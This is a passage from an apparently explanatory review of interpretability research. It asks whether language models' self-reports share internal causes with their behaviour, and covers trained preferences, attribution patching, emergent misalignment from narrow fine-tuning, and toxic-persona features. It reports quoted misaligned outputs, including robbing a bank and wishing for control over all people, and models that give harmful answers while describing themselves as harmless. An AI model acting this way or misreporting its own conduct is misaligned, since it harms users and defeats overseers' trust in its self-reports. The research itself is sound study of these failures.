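The choices might also depend on a stored fact. If the model has learned that Prometheus likes noise, it could use that knowledge both to pick a hotel and to describe the preference. The report would then share a cause with the behavior, but it would be knowledge about a character, which is less than "introspection" suggests. The same team later ran similar experiments in which the models chose for themselves instead of as characters, and found similar results. That makes it less likely that the effect depends on role-play, but it doesn't show whether choices and reports share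 a cause. Testing that requires access to the model's weights.

### Choices improve before reports do

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained rank-8 adapters on all layers, using training data that consisted of choices for 100 characters, with no self-reports.

Training replaced the models' common-sense preferences with random ones. Models of every size learned to choose well, with decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32B model began to recover its original, moderate faithfulness.

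In the 4B and 8B models, faithfulness ended up clearly negative, meaning they tended to report liking what they avoided. A model that had learned nothing reportable about the random weights would score about zero, so training on choices must have affected the reports too, but in the wrong direction. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. Reports could therefore be inaccurate even if the same component changes both choices and reports, since later layers might use it with opposite signs for the two.

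The researchers then tried 15 random combinations of training settings for the 32B model and kept the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. At checkpoint 1000, a copy saved early in that run, decision performance was 0.82 and faithfulness was about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, they had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model's choices improved slightly while its reports became much more faithful, although the training data still contained no reports.

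The researchers selected these settings partly for faithfulness, so the run shows that training on choices can produce accurate reports, but not how often it does. The run is useful because it provides two versions of one model that make similar choices but differ greatly in how well they describe those choices.

### The layers that hold the preference

To find where each version's preferences are stored, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in more and more of the model's 64 layers, once from the bottom up and once from the top down. At each stage, they remeasured how well the choices and the reports matched the secret weights. They noted the layer at which each score was halfway between its starting and final values. In the later checkpoint, these halfway points came five or six layers earlier.

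Layer order matters because a layer can use only what lower layers have added to the residual stream, at the same token or, through attention, at earlier tokens. Suppose the base model has components around layer 40 that turn a preference into a description. If fine-tuning makes layer 50 add the preference to the residual stream, the preference can still affect whether the model answers A or B, but the components at layer 40 can't use it. The training loss depends only on the choice, so it does not penalize adding the preference at a layer too high for those components to use.

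Atkinson and colleagues offer a similar explanation as speculation, and comparing two checkpoints can't confirm it, because 2,000 more steps of training may have changed much else. In their next, more direct experiment, they controlled where the 40-layer, 14B model could store the preferences. This model had not learned to report accurately when they trained all its layers, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Decision performance still reached at least 0.75.

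Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers froze the lower layers instead. Faithfulness was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen. The improvement can therefore be explained by the position of the trainable layers rather than their number. This also suggests a partial explanation for the smaller models' results. The 14B model may form two versions of a preference, a lower one that supports accurate reports and a higher one that interferes with them, while the 4B and 8B models form only the higher one.

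The researchers also tested two Gemma 4 models, the small E4B and a 31B model. Of 15 training runs with different settings, only runs on the 31B model combined decision performance of at least 0.9 with faithfulness of at least 0.8. In the other runs with good decision performance, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below. The one faithful adapter they examined held its preferences early in the network, as in Qwen. However, faithfulness in the Gemma runs either rose together with decision performance or stayed low, without the late jump seen in the Qwen run. That jump may therefore be particular to the Qwen model or its training settings, but the connection between location and accurate reports has appeared in both families.

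### Measuring which weights each task uses

Choices and reports may be using the same part of the adapter if a preference in the right place improves the reports. Researchers can test this directly with *activation patching*, in which they replace one component's output, run the model again and see what changes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that this takes a separate run for every component on every example. An adapter like this one has seven matrices in each of 64 layers, or 448 in all, each with thousands of outputs.

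*Attribution patching* is a faster approximation. It uses the gradient, which records how much the result would change for a tiny change in each output. In the form that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives,

estimated effect = (new output − old output) × gradient

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. But the formula assumes that the effect grows linearly.

Estimating an adapter's effect from the gradient can give the wrong answer. Suppose an adapter adds 2 to some number, and the error is (2 − x)², where x goes from 0 with the adapter off to 2 with it fully on. Turning it on reduces the error from 4 to 0, so the true effect is −4. The estimate is the change in x, which is 2, times the gradient, which is −2(2 − x). At x = 0 the gradient is −4, so the estimate is −8, twice the true effect. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the estimate is also 0.

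Both errors occur in real models. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates were typically about twice the true effect and explained only 27 percent of its variation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the zero-gradient problem and proposes a remedy called *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over several points between off and on. In the example, the gradients at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 are −3 and −1. Their average is −2, so the estimate is 2 × −2 = −4, which equals the true effect.

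Atkinson and colleagues used seven such points. They measured the adapter's effect on the model's prediction of "A" or "B" in the choice task, and on the digits of the reported weights in the report task. This gave each task a list of scores, one for every output of every adapter matrix. They call the cosine similarity between the two lists *attribution similarity*. It measures how much the two tasks rely on the same parts of the adapter.

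To get many models to compare, the researchers froze the two checkpoints of the 32B model and trained small rank-2 adapters on them, each for 24 steps on one new character. Each character got two adapters with the same data and starting values, one on the early checkpoint and one on the late checkpoint. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the late one reported accurately. Faithfulness in these pairs was above 0.9 for the late adapter and below 0.3 for the early one.

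The faithful adapters had an average attribution similarity of 0.34, and the unfaithful ones 0.08. The layers that mattered most also differed:

| Adapter | Most important layer for choices | Most important layer for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 38 | 38 |
| Unfaithful | 49 | 38 |

Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. In the unfaithful adapters, choices depended most on layer 49, which comes too late to influence layer 38. This fits the account in which the mechanism for describing preferences stays in place and training determines whether the preference is in an early enough layer for that mechanism to use.

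The pairs also show that the late checkpoint had learned something beyond the 100 sets of weights. It had never seen the new characters, yet after 24 training steps on choices alone, it could report their preferences. Longer training seems to have changed the network so that it also stored new preferences where its reports could draw on them. Atkinson and colleagues do not know what causes this change.

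### How much the similarity score can tell

The difference between the groups is fairly robust. It was still 0.21 in ten pairs that the researchers chose at random, without requiring good choices or a clear contrast in faithfulness. But it depends on a careful approximation. The difference was 0.10 or less with one to three integration points, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four or more. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) cites work that lists errors in this kind of estimate as an open problem.

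The score is much less useful for judging a single model. Similarity varied more among faithful adapters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, than among unfaithful ones, at 0.10. If both groups followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.28 would wrongly pass about 2 percent of unfaithful adapters and miss about 40 percent of faithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some faithful adapters with low scores may be correct confabulators, whose reports are accurate but come from a separate mechanism. If so, the score would be detecting grounding, and faithfulness would be the wrong standard for evaluating it.

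Every faithful adapter was on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so any other difference between the checkpoints could have affected the scores. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint, which described some of them much better than others. The characters it described more accurately tended to have higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.375), which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. This comparison comes closest to judging individual reports, but it provides only weak evidence.

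Attribution scores also only estimate causes, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with their cross-task test, switching on only the matrices that mattered most for the other task. For example, if the model's predictions differ from the full adapter's by 2.0 with every matrix off and by 0.5 with ten on, those ten recover 75 percent of the effect. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share.

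This is the study's best evidence for a shared pathway, but sharing may not explain all of the 8- to 12-fold gap. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the faithful adapters. The researchers see this as a further sign of sharing, but a random choice uses no information from the other task. This result may instead mean that any given number of matrices recovers more in a faithful adapter, whichever task it is doing.

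### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Work on factual knowledge supports the idea that location matters. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on new biomedical and academic facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. For example, one model learned which protein is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that protein, and was then asked which drug targets the protein expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at least 97 percent of the individual facts but answered only 5 to 18 percent of the questions that required combining them.

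The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another and let the model continue. With the best pair of layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 percent. These figures are an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers by checking against the correct answers. Copying adds no new information, and copying the representation of an unrelated fact helped much less, so the facts must already have been in the network, in places where the reasoning process could not use them.

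The copies that worked best went from early or late layers to the middle ones. Atkinson and colleagues write of "early" layers, but layers 10 to 20 of the 14B model are between a quarter and half of the way up, and layer 38 of the 32B model is about 60 percent up. This suggests refining the account for preferences. A preference may need to be in the middle of the network to be reportable, and the lowest layers might work no better than the highest. The single-layer adapters that changed both risky choices and self-descriptions in Gemma 3 also worked best in the middle.

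Dai and colleagues also propose that a model's representation of a fact can stop changing once the model recalls the fact correctly, because the training loss is then almost zero. At checkpoint 1000 the Qwen model still made imperfect choices, so its loss could continue to change the network. That might be why its preferences moved, though neither team tested this.

Dai and colleagues added a training objective that makes the middle layer's representation resemble a later layer's. Accuracy on combined questions then nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20 percent in two Llama models. They found the gap between recall and use with both full fine-tuning and adapters. This is relevant because Atkinson and colleagues studied only adapters, and a model whose own weights change might store its preferences differently.

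### When the model can write before it answers

In all the Qwen results above, the model had to answer immediately. Atkinson and colleagues also tested the 32B checkpoints in reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thoughts before answering. Training had never used this mode. Faithfulness stayed fairly high across the checkpoints, without the early collapse.

The order of the layers may explain this. A late layer can't pass information directly to an earlier one, but it can influence the next word, which the first layer then receives as input. A model that writes "Prometheus would take the noisier hotel" can use that sentence in every layer when it then reports a weight. Dai and colleagues found a similar benefit from writing out the steps, which raised accuracy on the biomedical combined questions from 12 to 39 percent in the largest Qwen model they tested.

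But a model that can write before it answers might also imagine several choices and infer its weights from them, much as the researchers do with their regression. Such a report would still be grounded, because it would depend on the process that makes the choices, but the model would be learning about its preference by observing what it chooses. The researchers evaluated a single training run and did not examine which method the model used.

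## Internal features behind broadly misaligned models

Some fine-tunes as narrow as the one on hotel preferences change a model's conduct on almost every subject. In a second study of insecure code, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on such code praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

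Broadly misaligned models are a useful test of shared pathways because their training examples contain neither the broad misconduct nor any description of the model. If training changes both how a model behaves and how it describes itself, one internal change may have produced both effects.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that change in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Every such dataset produced a broadly misaligned model, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

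To compare the models' internals, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a dictionary like a crosscoder's but trained on the activations of a single model. It approximates the residual stream at one layer as a sum:

stream ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one latent, and each a is that latent's activation on the current token. The dictionary had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The researchers trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining. They then searched for the latents behind the misalignment:

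1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried these 40 at many strengths, allowing at most 10 percent incoherent answers, and selected the ten with the strongest effect. They also subtracted the ten from the misaligned models.

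The steering is necessary because fine-tuning changes many latents unrelated to harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on four open models and found that the size of a latent's change did not predict how much misalignment it could cause.

The strongest latent in GPT-4o was number 10 in the ranking, which the OpenAI researchers named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those with instructions to play a character without rules. When one of these prompts was paired at random with a harmless one, it activated the latent more strongly about 96 percent of the time. Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned,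 in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

The rise in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. The activation also rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Steering with this latent produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. Steering with other latents, several of them related to sarcasm, could produce more factual errors. The models trained on code had the most distinctive mixture of active latents and the most distinctive misbehavior.

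Vetter and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They measured each misaligned model against one trained on good answers from the same field, so changes that come from training on medicine or law cancel out. In Gemma 3 27B, a single latent related to jailbreak characters raised the misalignment rate to 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. This latent was exceptional, since only about a fifth of the latents they selected by hand caused any misalignment. In the three smaller models, though, randomly chosen latents from the same pool almost never did.

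A dictionary trained on the base model contains only features that existed before the fine-tuning. Researchers can use it to show that an old feature is enough to cause the behavior, but they could miss a new one, so Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest crosscoders for longer training.

They also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. After they fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5 percent, although the toxic persona latent did not fully return to its original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so its general conduct had recovered more than its coding.

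*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such repairs. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, 40 examples of safe financial advice repaired a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even when trained on bad advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, renewed training on bad advice misaligned the model again. The lasting protection seems to have come largely from the difference in length.

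### Removing misalignment with another model's direction

If different bad datasets cause the same internal change, a direction found in one misaligned model should have the same effect in another. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. As Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method, Soligo's team averaged one misaligned model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the vector's direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and x is the residual stream, removal replaces x with x − (x·u)u, which has no component along u to pass to later layers.

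*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. But those datasets all consisted of requests for advice. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to code and to "unpopular aesthetic preferences", such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content.

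| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have the same effect, so Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. The model's misalignment rose significantly, whereas removing its own direction reduced it. Changing the data format had also roughly halved the misalignment that training produced, so some code directions may be noisy because they are based on relatively few misaligned answers. But removing a purely noisy direction should have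 had little effect. The evidence supports a common direction for bad advice in conversational form, but not for emergent misalignment in general.

### Whether the same features change self-description

All these experiments measured how harmful the models' answers were. The OpenAI prompts come closest to including self-report, because about a third of the 44 ask for the model's opinions or what it would do with power. When researchers steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent and a user offered it one wish, it wished for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". The latent can therefore change what a model says it wants, as well as what it advises.

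That is still far from a measured effect on self-report. The main score combines these answers with replies about hangovers and scuba diving. The grading rules also don't count a wish for power as misaligned if the question invites it and the model proposes no harm, so a model could say openly that it wants power and still score well. The researchers did not ask the steered model to rate its own safety or honesty. Soligo and colleagues likewise derived their direction from aligned and misaligned answers and tested whether it made models more or less aligned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* collected self-ratings but did not test whether an internal feature controls them.

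Vetter and colleagues offer two further hints. When they steered Gemma 3 27B with its jailbreak latent, it called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that these were hypothetical. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that harmful fine-tuning had weakened a latent labeled as relating to claims of being an assistant. Strengthening this latent reduced the misalignment rate of a model trained on bad medical advice from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. If the label is right, a feature involved in how the model presents itself also affects what it recommends. But such labels are short summaries of the text that activates a latent, and the researchers measured only the model's recommendations.

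A direct test would be to add the toxic persona latent to GPT-4o, and subtract it from a misaligned model, while asking each model for advice and about its own values. As with the risk vector, researchers would also need to ask the models about other people.

### A change of character

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that during pretraining, a model learns to continue text from many kinds of people and fictional characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so helps the model fit the data, and the character's other behaviors become more likely too. If this is right, we would expect both the model's advice and its self-description to change.

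The researchers tested the middle step by adding the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o without further training. This lowered the model's loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good ones. Because training reduces loss, training on bad advice would tend to activate the latent.

This explanation would account for self-reports without introspection, because a character who recommends robbing banks will also answer questions about its wishes in character. Skeptics explain the risk-seeking models the same way, and this version adds a candidate feature that could produce the character. In the terms of Atkinson and colleagues, the report could still be grounded, because the persona would cause both the report and the conduct. But it would be faithful only if the character is candid. A con artist, for example, might give harmful advice and call itself trustworthy,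 in which case the shared cause would produce a false report.

Reasoning models show some more direct signs of a persona. The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for insecure code or wrong advice. These models sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in the reasoning they wrote before answering. They mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice did. The study counted these references, but the counts do not show that writing them caused the harmful answers.

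The strongest evidence for a persona that exists before fine-tuning comes from Nadaf's work on Qwen2.5-14B. The model generated a reply under a neutral prompt, then processed that reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions, called a *subspace*, from many such differences in four fields.

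Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4 percent. But when Nadaf removed it only after fine-tuning, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained. The persona may be necessary for misalignment to develop but not the only thing that maintains it, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention. Removal during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have taken away the model's capacity to play any bad character.

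Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the base model's activation space. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73, so answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data. When they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, distance made no difference. This is good evidence against a complete switch to one character in every context, but weaker evidence against a persona whose activity varies with the prompt, much as the toxic persona latent's does.

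The result also matters for self-report. A question about a model's values may be far from a question about blood donation. If so, training on bad medical advice should change the model's self-description less than its medical advice, even if both changes have the same cause. Measuring how far self-report questions are from the training data would show whether distance explains some of the gaps between what models say about themselves and what they do.

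*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that alignment training builds shared directions that keep a model safe in many fields, and that narrow fine-tuning weakens or reverses them. This account doesn't require a new character. Results from the open models partly support both accounts, since harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks and manipulation while weakening features for refusal and the assistant's identity. Weakening the assistant's identity could also change both advice and self-description, but the new self-description might be confused or resemble the base model's rather than a villain's.

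### The drift that fine-tunes have in common

Two misaligned models may show similar internal changes simply because both were fine-tuned. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) provide a control in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, such as honesty and humility, self-preservation or acquiring resources. For each copy, they averaged the change in activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. The cosine similarity between these average changes was positive for all 276 pairs of copies, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Much of the similarity came from a common "fine-tuned" direction, which accounted for about 52 percent of each change's length (norm).

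A shared component can make two vectors look similar even when their trait parts are opposite. If the first number in each vector represents the drift and the second represents the trait, then (4, 3) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.28. Without the first number, their cosine is −1. A shared component can also make unrelated traits look related. If two vectors each have 52 percent of their length along the same direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is about 0.52², or 0.27. That is far above chance, but it would show only that both models had been fine-tuned.

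Even with the common direction removed, traits that had moved in opposite directions in the models' behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in activation space than randomly chosen pairs (p = 0.68). Relations between traits in models' behavior therefore need not appear in their average activation changes. One limitation is that neutral prompts may not bring out the trait. Another is that these copies started from a base model, so some of the common direction may reflect learning to answer questions at all.

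However, chat models can also shift in similar directions when fine-tuned on different data. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four chat models along seven directions, including harmlessness and power-seeking, in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, and the two changes differed mainly in size. High cosine similarities are much more likely to arise by chance with only seven measurements per model than in the full activation space. Even so, a researcher who compared only the directions could have mistaken the mathematics model for a misaligned one.

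Drift shared by fine-tuned models affects the main results on emergent misalignment less than it affects a raw comparison of fine-tunes. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on aligned answers from its activations on misaligned ones, which removes any drift present in both. Nadaf removed the common component from three models trained on bad advice and still found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But random adapters have not learned to give advice, so what the three models share could still include the style of their training data. Vetter and colleagues used benign fine-tunes, which are a better control for style.

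Drift in traits that fine-tuning didn't target can also create a false link between self-report and behavior. In Qwen3.5-9B, Hunter and colleagues averaged the effect on each trait of fine-tunes that targeted other traits. Claims of sentience rose by 0.72 on their standardized scale, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56, and care for the user fell by 0.99. Training on data meant to bring out no particular trait moved all three in the same directions, but less. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its base model, which suggests that fine-tuning was partly undoing the earlier post-training. If someone trained this model on bad advice and found it had become both more harmful and readier to claim feelings, they would need a second model, trained on good advice in the same format, to tell whether the bad advice caused either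 change.

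## Harmful models that admit it and harmful models that do not

Two studies from 2026 measured both what models did and how they described themselves, which the experiments on internal features did not. In one, retraining restored a model's self-description more fully than its behavior. In the other, three of the six harmful models identified with a misaligned AI system and the other three with an aligned one.

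### Damage and repair

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Laurène Vaugrante, Anietta Weckauff and Thilo Hagendorff trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) twice. The first round used either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. The second used correct answers for the trivia models and secure code for the code models. With the three originals, this made 15 models, six of them misaligned and six realigned. None of the training examples included a request for the model to assess itself.

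The researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts that invite insults, stereotypes, illegal schemes or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and only the worst of the ten counted.

In the intentions test, the model was asked which of two things it would do in each hypothetical scenario. For example, if its actions might cause harm as a side effect, would it reduce the harm as far as possible, or accept the harm if that served its goals?

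For self-assessment, the model classified itself as harmless or harmful in four ways. It chose between the two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, rated how well a statement described it, and answered an unrelated question in one of two languages. For the language version, the prompt gave a rule, for example that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, so the model indirectly described itself by its choice of language. The final score was the mean of the four results. The intentions and self-assessment tests also covered five other contrasts, including honest versus dishonest.

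With all scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the rank correlation across the 15 models was 0.90 between harmfulness and intentions and 0.89 between intentions and self-assessment. The correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment, given earlier as 0.79, is about 0.8 among the six misaligned models but about 0.4 among the six realigned ones. These last two figures are calculated from the published averages, and six models are too few to make either precise.

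The averages for each model show where the two scores separate:

| Training data and model | Harmfulness, misaligned | Harmfulness, realigned | Self-assessed harm, misaligned | Self-assessed harm, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Trivia, average | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
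| Code, full | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Code, mini | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Code, nano | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The original models scored at most 0.08 on either measure. For the trivia models, retraining reversed about 80 percent of the average rise in self-assessed harm but only about 44 percent of the rise in harmfulness. The full-size model recovered almost completely on both. The mini and nano models went back to describing themselves as mostly harmless, but their worst answers stayed nearly as bad as before retraining. Self-reports would therefore have been badly misleading about whether retraining had worked on the two smaller models.

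Size may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers trained the nano models with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1, compared with 2 for the others, so gentler retraining could partly explain nano's weak recovery. That explanation doesn't apply to mini, which had the same multiplier as the full model.

The code models do not follow the same pattern. After realignment, the mini model's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32, while its self-assessed harm rose slightly, by 0.07. If a single internal quantity controlled both scores in the same direction, both should have fallen, but such a small rise in one model is weak evidence against a shared cause.

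### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Harmfulness counts the worst of ten answers, while self-assessment is an average, and this alone could produce a gap. Suppose that retraining reduces the share of harmful answers from one in two to one in ten. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which falls only from 99.9 percent to 65 percent. An average over single answers would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A model whose conduct and self-image had improved by exactly the same amount could therefore look much like the trivia models, with a harmfulness score that lags behind. The researchers chose the worst answer deliberately, to capture what each model is capable of, but that makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

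The intentions test suggests another possible explanation. After retraining, the trivia models' average rate of choosing the harmful option fell from 0.92 to 0.09, and nano's fell from 0.82 to 0.03, though nano's written answers hardly improved. Choosing what to do in a scenario seems closer to conduct than to self-description, yet it recovered along with self-description. Perhaps retraining repaired how these models pick between short options more than how they write at length, and the difference between describing and acting mattered little. However, a hypothetical choice is arguably a kind of self-report too. The two short-answer tests also do not always change together, since the mini code model chose harmful options less often after retraining (0.05, down from 0.27) but did not rate itself as less harmful.

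Vaugrante and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. They acknowledge that a model may have learned to describe itself as misaligned without examining its own behavior, though they think the reversal after realignment suggests a consistent representation of the model's behavioral state. One shared pathway could explain that reversal, but so could two separate pathways that the same data damaged and then repaired at different speeds.

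### Six datasets and two self-images

Weckauff and colleagues adapted the same harmfulness and self-assessment tests for an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B. They fine-tuned six copies with identical LoRA settings, each on either insecure code or bad advice about finance, extreme sports, medicine, law or security. GPT-4o mini scored the responses, and those scoring above 3 out of 5 counted as harmful.

The researchers also tested identity more directly. In each of 150 trials, the model read descriptions of two AI systems and named the one it more closely resembled in values, tendencies and typical behavior. For example, one description might be of a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes and declines harmful requests, and the other of an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary.

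The models trained on advice about finance, sports and medicine chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 percent of trials. This broadly fits their conduct, since they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 87 to 93 percent of the test questions. The models trained on insecure code, security and law chose the aligned system every time, yet their harmful-response rates by the same measure were 65, 97 and 92 percent. Weckauff and colleagues call the finance, sports and medical models *coherent-persona* models and the other three *inverted-persona* models.

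The insecure-code model would reach its 65 percent rate on the ten-attempt measure if one answer in ten were harmful, and a model that is harmless nine times out of ten would be accurate in describing itself as more like the aligned system. This explanation fits the security and legal models less well, because to reach 97 and 92 percent they must have given harmful answers at least 30 and 22 percent of the time, respectively. They were also about as harmful on this measure as the finance, sports and medical models, so the amount of harm does not explain why only the latter three chose the misaligned description.

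In a second test, the researchers asked each model to pick out its own writing. They paired the model's actual answer to a question with a substitute of similar length and style, which the original Qwen had written to have the opposite degree of harm. The finance, sports and medical models picked their own answers 99, 93 and 88 percent of the time when those answers were harmful, but no more often than chance when they were harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answers 97 percent of the time when they were harmless and only 14 percent when they were harmful. The security and legal models also favored the harmless answer.

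Neither group of models showed much ability to recognize its own answers. If a model ignored authorship and always chose according to harmfulness, its success rates on harmful and harmless answers would add up to about 100 percent. The insecure-code model's rates add up to 111 percent, so its choices mostly reflect a fixed assumption that its own answers are harmless, which was wrong whenever the real answer was harmful.

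The pattern held up, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Claimed its own harmful answers | Claimed its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medicine | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Law | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The figures for harmless answers from the finance, sports and medical models are each based on only six to eight answers, because the Llama experiment used the most harmful of ten attempts. But the same datasets produced models that admit they are harmful in both model families, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

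The 100 percent figures make the split look more complete than it is. On the four-part self-assessment, where 1 means fully misaligned, the original Qwen scored 0.04 and the insecure-code, security and legal models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, so fine-tuning had moved their self-descriptions some way towards misalignment. Among the other three, the finance model's self-assessment matched its behaviour most closely, while the sports and medical models rated themselves as less misaligned than their answers suggested.

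The division also disappeared in a task about specific answers. Before responding to a question, each model predicted the harmfulness score that a safety evaluator would give its response. All six models predicted scores that were too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones. Seeing the answer first helped only a little, and the models made the same errors when they rated other models' answers. If the security model firmly believed that everything it writes is safe, it should have predicted low scores throughout. However, Weckauff and colleagues point out that models would make the same errors if they had little idea of the score and guessed near the middle, so this test is weak evidence about what the models represent.

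### What separates the datasets

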